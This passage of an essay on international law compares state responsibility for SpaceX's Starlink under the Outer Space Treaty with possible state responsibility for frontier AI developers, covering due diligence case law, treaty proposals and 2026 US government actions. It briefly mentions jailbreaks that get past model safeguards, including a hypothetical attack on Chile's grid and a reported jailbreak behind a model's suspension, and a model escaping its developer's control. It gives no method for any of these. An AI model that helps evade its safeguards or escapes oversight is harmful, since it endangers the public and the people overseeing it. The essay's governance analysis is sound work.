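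These rules would not settle Russia's dispute with the United States. UNIDIR's *Outer Space & Use of Force* (2024) notes that Article III extends the UN Charter's ban on the use of force to outer space. By Nasu's reasoning, a state could treat an attack on a satellite it had registered as a use of force against itself, even if the satellite was a valid target in the war. Denmark goes further and claims neutral status for satellites on its register. Nasu rejects this, partly because neutral status would oblige the state to stop a belligerent from using the satellite. Few governments with a commercial space industry would want that duty.

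In a student paper, *Dual-Use Satellites and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Niiles (2026) sees a contradiction between two rules. Ukraine's use of a satellite makes it a target, but Article VI makes a different state, the one that licensed the company, responsible for it. Niiles is right that this could spread a war. But the rules concern different questions, namely whether the satellite may be attacked and which state is responsible for it. Similarly, a Russian strike on a foreign-owned factory in Ukraine could be lawful without making the owner's country a party to the war.

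### Five decisions compared

The table applies both readings of Article VI, and the ordinary rules of attribution, to five decisions about Starlink.

| Decision | Traditional reading | Rival reading | Ordinary attribution | Rule breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in Ukraine, February 2022 | American act | US answers only for its oversight | SpaceX's act | None towards Ukraine; Russia could allege partiality |
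| Refusal near Crimea, September 2022 | American act, if declining to serve is a space activity | US answers only for its oversight | SpaceX's act, unless sanctions required it | None |
| Kherson shutdown, 2022 | American act | US answers only for its oversight | SpaceX's act, on present evidence | None clear |
| Service in Iran, from 2022 | American act | US answers for not enforcing licence limits | SpaceX's act, but the US government smuggled terminals | Radio Regulations, probably |
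| Limits of October 2026 | American act | American act if the White House ordered them | American act if the White House ordered them | None clear |

The choice of reading matters most for the Kherson shutdown, which did serious harm. There is no good evidence that the government ordered it, and only the traditional reading makes it an American act. If the United States had promised Ukraine by treaty to keep its communications running, Musk's order could have been an American breach under Article VI. Without such a promise, Ukraine could at most have relied on the weak argument about due regard.

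Article VI may not have been needed to hold the United States responsible in October 2026, because a White House order would be the government's own act. If SpaceX acted alone, Ukraine would be in the same position as it was after Kherson.

The activation of Starlink in February 2022 was a private act, but the US government soon acted too, when USAID bought and shipped terminals. If US sanctions really prohibited the service near Crimea, that prohibition was also an act of the government, even though nobody in Washington decided what should happen that night. But a state may normally forbid its companies to trade with occupied territory, so the prohibition doesn't give Ukraine a claim either.

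Iran is the only complainant that can cite a clear rule. But the Board's explicit finding in March 2026 was against Norway, and the United States disputes the Board's interpretation, so the evidence shows only that it is probably responsible.

### What supervision would have required

The United States has to authorize and continually supervise SpaceX whichever reading is right. It met that duty in Ukraine by the standard of what governments normally do, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw the satellites and few national space laws require regulators to ask about customers.

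That standard seems too low for a network that armies depend on. A regulator cannot tell whether a company's activities conform to international law if it does not know that the company has started or stopped serving one side in a war. Two months into the war in Ukraine, Fitzgerald and Thompson (2022) asked in *What Does Starlink’s Participation in Ukrainian Defense Reveal About U.S. Space Policy?* whether American policy was ready to control private actors in space.

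American law offers a model in its shutter control over imaging satellites. *From Imagery to Targeting*, published by Articles of War, describes the licensing of these satellites as a reflection of Article VI. An equivalent rule for communications could require SpaceX to notify the government before it changed service in a war zone, and to record who ordered the change and why. In an emergency such as February 2022, SpaceX could instead give notice within a day or two after the change. Such a rule would have given officials a chance to object before the Kherson shutdown. They might not have objected, since some reportedly shared Musk's fear of escalation, but Ukraine would have known which government to ask for an explanation.

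In the Iranian case, the FCC would have had to order SpaceX to disconnect the terminals, enforcing a condition that the American government said was already in the licence. That would have met Iran's complaint, but it would also have cut off Iranians whom another part of the US government was trying to help. If the White House ordered the October limits, closer supervision of SpaceX would not have protected Ukraine, because the supervising government had itself imposed the restriction.

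Supervision could also make the United States more likely to be held responsible. Nelson observes on Völkerrechtsblog that authorizing and supervising a company can themselves lead to attribution. If an official tells SpaceX to go ahead with a shutdown, it is harder to call the shutdown a private decision. If the rival reading is correct, a government that wants to avoid responsibility has some reason to stay out of such decisions, though it risks a complaint that it failed to supervise. Under the traditional reading, staying out would not help, because the United States would be responsible for the company's decision anyway.

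## What international law asks of states whose companies build frontier AI

Article VI makes the United States responsible for SpaceX's satellites, but no treaty makes a state responsible for the company's Grok AI models or any other developer's. The Outer Space Treaty applies only to AI that is used in space, so it does not cover a model running in a data centre in Texas. *Space AI* (2025) notes that Article VI still applies to a spacecraft with AI on board, though it is unclear how it applies if the AI makes an unexpected decision that contributes to an accident.

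A foreign government that suffers harm from such a model has to rely on the ordinary rules of international law. If the developer's home government ordered the harmful act, the law treats the act as that government's own. If it did not, the foreign government's best argument is that the home government breached its duty of due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states. International courts and tribunals developed that duty in disputes over fumes, naval mines and river pollution.

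### How far due diligence reaches

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the Trail Smelter tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set limits on the smelter's emissions.

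The case resembles Article VI in that a state answered for a private company. But Canada had agreed in a 1935 treaty to pay for past damage and let the tribunal decide the rest, so the tribunal did not have to impose responsibility on an unwilling government. The tribunal also had years of scientific measurements that traced the fumes to a single smelter.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice considered how to establish what a state knew about events in its territory. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The court still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have noticed the minelaying, and it had warned nobody. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another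 state's rights, and that controlling a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. But it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled access to the direct evidence.

Pulp Mills, decided in 2010, is the best guide to what a regulator must do. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two foreign-owned mills on the river between them. The court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and monitor private operators as well as public ones. A state must also assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may seriously harm a neighbour. The court declared that Uruguay had broken its duty under a river treaty to notify and consult Argentina before authorizing the mills. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had regulated badly or that the one mill in operation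 had polluted the river unlawfully, and the court refused to order the mill dismantled.

The court's climate opinion of July 2025 applied the duty to a much more diffuse harm. Greenhouse gases come from almost every country, and no scientist can trace a particular flood to one power station the way the Trail tribunal traced fumes to a smelter. The court still called the standard of care stringent, and said that more capable states must do more and that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay.

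The climate opinion is the most relevant of the four decisions to AI because harm from a model, like climate harm, could have many contributors and occur far from the developer's home country. But all four decisions concerned physical activities, and governments disagree about whether the duty extends to harm through computer networks. In 2021 the United States told a UN group of experts that it had not found the state practice needed to treat due diligence as a general legal obligation in that area. This is a serious obstacle to applying the duty to AI because many of the leading developers are American.

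### Knowing, foreseeing and preventing

A government that accepts the duty is not expected to prevent every harm. The complaining state has to show three things, each harder to prove for an AI model than for a smelter: that the government knew or should have known of the danger, that harm of that general kind was foreseeable, and that the government could have done something about it.

Knowledge is hard to prove because most of the evidence is inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers reveal little about their safety practices, testing or internal governance, which makes safety claims hard to verify and liability hard to establish. It also warns that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators knowing. Albania could hardly claim ignorance of ships laying mines in a strait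 it guarded, but a government that has never asked a developer for its test results can truthfully claim ignorance. The complaining state then has to argue that the government should have asked.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely someone must have been able to predict it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because an AI agent caused it in a novel or obscure way. The article rejects that argument because it puts responsibility in the wrong place. American negligence law does not bind an international court, but the same answer makes sense between states. If a government knows that models can find security flaws, it can foresee that somebody will use a model in a cyberattack, even if it cannot predict the target or the method.

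Test results are also hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes evaluations of AI models as an immature science. Changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a model's score. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A government accused of ignoring a bad result could therefore argue that the result proved little, and one that relied on a good result could be blamed for doing so.

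A government usually has legal power over a developer on its territory, so it can require tests or delay a release to prevent harm. It is less clear which of these steps a reasonable government would take. In Pulp Mills, the court could compare the mill with a published European guide to the best available techniques for making pulp. The American government has a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but Kierans and colleagues propose six improvements, including guidance against "strategic overlooking" of known dangers, a phrase they borrow from research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

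Common practice is not always a defence in American courts. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An international court could reason similarly about a government that required no safety tests because other governments required none, but no court has yet done so for AI.

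Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further, arguing in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. This would make foreseeability much easier to show, because a state would have to act on a credible possibility of such harm.

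Druzin and colleagues' argument is strongest as an answer to governments that want to wait for proof, and weaker as the basis for one state's claim against another. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. Even if they are right, the state is responsible for its failure to regulate, and the developer's conduct is not attributed to it.

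### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first international treaty on AI in May 2024. Article 3 of the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other companies, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

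Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union said it would use its AI Act to apply the principles to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. This coverage depends on where a system reaches the market, so it includes an American developer's sales in France but not a French developer's sales in Kenya. Article VI instead assigns supervision to a state connected with the operator.

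The convention is also flexible. It creates no new human rights obligations, according to the Council of Europe's report on the text (2024). A party may rely on its existing laws, and its measures may include non-binding guidance. Article 9 requires measures to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not make a state responsible to other states for what a company did.

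The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a model that escaped its developer's control before release only if a court thought the tests had carried that risk.

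CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the convention's failure to cover public and private actors equally. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the lawyer Vladislava Stoyanova attributes the treaty's treatment of both groups to the setting of its negotiations. The United States, Japan and other countries outside Europe took part in them.

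The AI convention is not yet in force. According to a Council of Europe press release, it will enter into force just over three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified, on 15 May 2026, and it does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council. The convention had by June 2026 been open for signature for 21 months, since September 2024, whereas the Outer Space Treaty entered into force less than nine months after it opened.

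### Proposals that come closer to Article VI

One way to make governments supervise developers is to inspect the governments and certify their countries, as an International AI Organization proposed in 2023 would have done. To qualify, a country would have needed to license the training of any model that used more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the running of companies that trained such models, and the operation of large data centres. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one at which the EU's AI Act now presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

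National regulators would license and supervise the companies, which would keep international inspectors, and anyone who might steal secrets through them, away from the most advanced laboratories. The organization would check whether the regulators were doing their job, and could monitor companies directly if a small country asked it to. A country that failed the organization's checks would lose its certificate. Certified countries could then refuse its AI products and stop selling it advanced chips. In the version that Scholefield and colleagues describe, certified countries would have to restrict that trade to keep their own certificates.

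Aviation offers a precedent. The United States can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if that country's regulator does not meet international safety standards. The threat is effective because the airlines would lose valuable routes. A similar threat over AI would be less effective against the United States, because customers who refused American models would lose some of the best ones available. The proposal left compensation to each country's own liability law, so a foreign government would have had no claim to payment from the state that issued the licence.

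Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty with more direct control over models. Government AI safety institutes would set the computing threshold and test every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. They could also require a developer to present evidence that its risks stayed below a set level. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause.

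The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models and would need both the United States and China as members. It would define continuing supervision much more precisely than Article VI does, by specifying who tests a model, when, and what must follow a bad result. States would bear "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", but a developer's conduct would not count as the state's own. The treaty's listed provisions don't specify who would compensate victims or set a penalty for a state that refuses to order a pause. The review discusses trade restrictions as an incentive, so a later draft could include them.

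American proposals on compensation usually place liability on the company first. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states by Alex Tsalidis and the Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault. The harm would have to reach a threshold such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously. If several developers had contributed to the model, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them.

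The bill's liability rule resembles the Liability Convention's strict rule for damage on the ground, except that the developer pays instead of the state. Victims abroad might benefit too, because the bill applies if the AI model was commercially available in the state that passed it. To be compensated, they would still need to win in court, and the developer would need enough money or insurance to pay. It is a model bill, so it has no effect until a legislature passes it.

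Very few authors use space law as a model for governing AI developers. The clearest attempt is an undated application on the charitable funding site Manifund. The applicant, a lawyer who advises companies on the EU's AI Act, asks for $28,000 to begin adapting commercial space law to frontier AI, and says AI governance specialists have left this body of law "almost entirely unused". The applicant has an interest in saying so, but the other proposals support the claim. The proposal for an International AI Organization draws on aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules, and Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity.

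According to the application, aviation and nuclear power are worse models than space because those industries operate under clear national jurisdiction. This seems to misdescribe space law, since Article VI exists partly to tie each private operator to a state. The project would concentrate on private remedies, such as compulsory insurance, directors' duties and contractual rights to audit a company. It is a research plan with no finished rules yet, and the mechanisms it lists do not include making states answer for developers.

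The table sets the most developed proposals beside the space rule.

| Rule or proposal | Who authorizes | Who supervises | Who pays for harm | What happens to a state that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article VI and the Liability Convention | The appropriate state | The same state | The launching state, for physical damage | It is responsible to other states, but no court has automatic jurisdiction |
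| International AI Organization (2023) | National regulators | National regulators, which the organization checks | Whoever national law makes liable | It loses its certificate and access to markets |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | Safety institutes decide whether development may continue | Safety institutes and private auditors | Not specified | Not specified |
| Model bill for US states (2026) | Nobody | Nobody | The developer | Does not apply |

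Article VI, as traditionally read, requires a state to supervise its private space companies and makes it responsible for their conduct. None of the three AI proposals does both.

### A blackout in Chile

Suppose a British company trains a frontier model and sells access to it worldwide. Britain does not require a licence. In the company's own tests, the model is good at finding flaws in the software that controls power stations. The company adds a filter to block dangerous requests and releases the model without showing the government the test results. Three months later, criminals in a third country get past the filter and use the model to attack Chile's electricity grid. Much of Chile loses power for four days, and eighty people die, many of them in hospitals.

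Under due diligence, Chile has to show that the British government itself was at fault, because criminals carried out the attack and a company released the model. Chile would first have to trace the attack to the model, probably with the help of records that the company holds in Britain. It would then have to show that Britain knew of the danger or should have known. Britain could answer that the company told it nothing. Chile could reply that a country with its own AI testing institute could have asked, and that the climate opinion sets a higher standard for capable states.

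Chile would also have to show that a reasonable government would have required tests before release, or at least a report of the results. Even then, Chile might not receive compensation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because nobody had shown that a proper effort would have stopped the killing. Britain could similarly argue that the criminals would have used another model or found the flaw themselves.

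Now suppose both countries have joined a treaty that copies Article VI, with "frontier AI" in place of "outer space". Under the traditional reading, the release would count as Britain's act. Chile would not have to show that British regulators were careless, or even that they knew about the model, because the company's test results would probably count as Britain's own knowledge.

Chile would still have to identify a rule that the release had broken, as Ukraine does in its dispute over Starlink. If the treaty forbade releasing a model with known abilities of this kind without effective safeguards, the company's test results and the failure of its filter would be strong evidence of a breach. Without such a rule, Chile could rely on the general duty to avoid serious harm to other states. Its case would be stronger than before, because it could point to the company's carelessness instead of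 having to prove the government's.

Under the rival reading, Britain is responsible only for failing to authorize and supervise the company. Chile would win easily on that point, because Britain had licensed nobody. If Britain had run a competent licensing system and the company had hidden its results, Chile would again have to argue something close to due diligence.

| What Chile must prove | Due diligence | Article VI-style rule, traditional reading | Article VI-style rule, rival reading |
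|---|---|---|---|
| The British government knew, or should have known, of the danger | Yes | No | Not if Britain licensed nobody |
| British oversight was inadequate | Yes, by the standard of a reasonable state | No | Yes, by the treaty's standard |
| The company's conduct broke an obligation that binds Britain | No | Yes | No |
| For compensation, better conduct would have prevented the harm | Yes, by the government | Yes, by the company | Yes, by the government |

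A treaty that also copied the Liability Convention's rule for damage on the ground would make Chile's claim simpler still. Chile would have to prove its losses and show that the model caused them, but would not have to prove any breach or fault. The two states would then argue about causation, with Britain saying the criminals caused the blackout and Chile answering that they could not have done it without the model. A falling rocket stage rarely raises that problem, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide how much a model must contribute to a crime before its home state has to pay.

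## 2025 and 2026: how the US government controls its AI companies

No treaty or federal statute requires the United States to license its frontier AI developers. Even so, in June 2026 the government twice decided who could use a new American model. By then it was also in court over excluding a developer that restricted military use. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare analysis published in October, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That seems a fair description of what companies experienced, but Article VI requires continuing supervision as well as authorization, and the American measures included little supervision.

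### Early access to new models

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it tells officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

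None of this is compulsory. A clause in the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. In a post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would have a chilling effect on free speech and innovation. As Just Security pointed out, the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and the order cites none that would allow it. On paper, the order creates neither authorization nor supervision, because developers can decline to take part and officials cannot refuse a release.

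The details are supposed to be in a separate framework, which the administration reportedly finalized in early August but did not publish. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does nothing about the leading Chinese ones. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September for information about the framework.

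Conner lists several things outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to other states. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test one of Anthropic's models before its release in June. If the framework prevented such tests, a foreign government would have to trust an American assessment without being able to read it or the rules behind it.

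### Two models withdrawn and one held back

The government soon used stronger powers. In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5. It had restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of users because of fears about cyberattacks. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The directive probably covered foreigners in the country because American export rules can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

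The letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic says a demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known, which rival models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government apparently learned of the jailbreak through Amazon. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders cannot tell who was right without the government's evidence. The models became available again on 1 July.

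Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that before then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. It did so under pressure from the administration.

The GPT-5.6 release is the closest of these episodes to authorization, since officials approved the first users before anyone else could have the model. But the process was informal, and OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no formal refusal to appeal. The directive on Fable 5 came after the release, so it was more like suspending a licence, although Anthropic had never held one and could not have known which condition it was breaking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind. Neither measure came with any announced oversight of the models after general release.

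For customers in Germany or India, the evening of 12 June was a little like the night in October when Ukraine's drones slowed down, because an American service stopped without warning. This time, Anthropic said publicly within hours that the US government had ordered the shutdown. Like a White House order to limit Starshield, the directive was the government's own act, and a foreign government would find it just as hard to show that the directive was unlawful.

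### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with a two-year contract, worth up to $200 million, which the Pentagon gave the company in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for military use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of Claude in weapons that kill without human control.

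In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law predated what AI can now do with data about Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives these details in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and treats most of them as undisputed.

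The raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Media reports afterwards said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, later wrote that such questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use of its technology.

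On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation came on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

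### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The first, section 3252, protects national security systems against sabotage by "an adversary". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its use.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on the first law, and Anthropic won on almost every point. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the statute. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable its model during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not do this.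 By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its lawyers' remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). On this reading, a company manipulates its product if it trains it to behave in a certain way, whatever the motive.

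The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is a narrower law. But Lin thought the government was punishing a critic, while the majority thought it was dropping a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. Lin also considered what Anthropic could do to a model already installed on the Pentagon's systems, while the majority was thinking about the next model, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

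The point about the next model is a good one, because Anthropic replaces Claude with a newly trained version instead of updating it, and whoever trains the new version shapes its behaviour. But the Pentagon tests each version before approving it, and every other AI developer shapes its models in the same way. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, supports her view.

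On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court agrees to a rehearing, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

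Throughout, the government was acting as a customer, not authorizing or supervising Anthropic in Article VI's sense. Lin and an article on Lawfare both observed that it could have dropped Anthropic under ordinary procurement law. The designation does not limit which models Anthropic trains or which foreign armies it sells them to.

### Anthropic and SpaceX compared

SpaceX and Anthropic each told a military what it could not do with the company's product. SpaceX objected to Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks, and Anthropic objected to two uses of Claude by the United States. But SpaceX had far more power than Anthropic over a service that its customer was already using.

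| | SpaceX and Ukraine | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| How the customer learned of the limit | Sometimes only when the connection failed | From the contract, and from months of negotiation |
| What the company can see | Where each terminal is and how fast it is moving | Not the Pentagon's prompts |
| What it can do to a service in use | Cut off a terminal, an area or anything above a set speed | Nothing to an installed model |
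| What it can do later | Change the settings again at any time | Train the next version differently, or stop supplying it |
| How the US government responded | Bought more service | Ordered agencies to stop using its products |

Anthropic's two prohibitions on the Pentagon were only contractual promises. The company could not enforce them technically, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A model can refuse a request because of its training, as happened in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version. But Anthropic sets this behavior before delivery and cannot adjust it during a battle.

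Anthropic came closest to SpaceX's position at a meeting in December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. Ukraine had been in much the same position in 2022, when it asked Musk during an operation to extend coverage to Sevastopol. A commander has good reason to dislike such an arrangement, which is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. But Claude would have kept running if the Pentagon had ignored the ban without calling, whereas Ukraine's boats lost their connection.

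The government was much harsher towards Anthropic, which had less power, than towards SpaceX. In February Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh the safety of American troops. In October, when Ukraine's drones slowed, he suggested that SpaceX could impose the restrictions under its own terms of service. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate, and the threats to SpaceX's funding came from members of Congress.

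Some reasons for the difference are respectable. Anthropic's limits applied to American forces, while SpaceX's applied to a foreign army. The Pentagon could also replace Claude with a rival model, but had no comparable replacement for Starlink. The less respectable reasons are that Anthropic had publicly criticized the administration's plans for AI, and that somebody in the White House may have wanted Ukraine's drones slowed. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes the difference harder to defend. If the test is whether a supplier can deny the use of its product, whatever its motive, SpaceX meets it more clearly than Anthropic does. As far as the public record shows, though, SpaceX has not refused American forces anything comparable.

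Anthropic's weakness at the Pentagon offers foreign governments little reassurance. Most customers use Claude over the internet, with the model running on remote computers. On 12 June, Anthropic cut off two models for all its customers in one evening. Unlike the Pentagon, a foreign ministry that relied on this service would be vulnerable to a cutoff, as Ukraine is with Starlink.

### Proposals for a statute

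When it withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei described such a process in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

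This comes closer to Article VI than anything the government did in 2026. A power to block training would work much like authorization, and resident evaluators would provide more continuous supervision than any American agency applies to Starlink's customers. But neither measure would make the United States answer to other countries for what a model did.

Anthropic circulated a milder bill in Congress, and Politico published the text in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state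 laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set stricter conditions for release. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Requiring testing before release resembles authorization, though the department would not have to certify that a model was safe.

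Critics mostly worry about what a government would do with such powers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any "regulatory choke point" will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers the voluntary tests that the Commerce Department's AI centre already runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part in these since 2024. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. If courts treat a model or its output as speech, the Constitution would also require a licensing law to provide clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge.

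The events of 2026 seem to support the think tank's warning, but they also count against its remedy. The government had no licensing statute and still forced two models offline, using export controls that, as Transformer complained, Congress had designed for something else. A statute could at least require the government to give reasons and allow companies to appeal. It would also replace rare, unpredictable orders with frequent, predictable ones. That would probably benefit a company whose product could otherwise be forced offline abruptly, but the benefit is less clear for a small developer that officials have not noticed.

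Any statute would also need a test for which models it covers. Lawmakers like to base it on the amount of computing power used in training, because they can measure that in advance. Tech Policy Press warns that developers can stay just under a threshold, or add dangerous abilities later with training that takes little computing power. It recommends using the threshold as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for significant changes after release, and incident reports. Continuing supervision of a model would consist of those last two measures.

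### The European Union supervises from the other end

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

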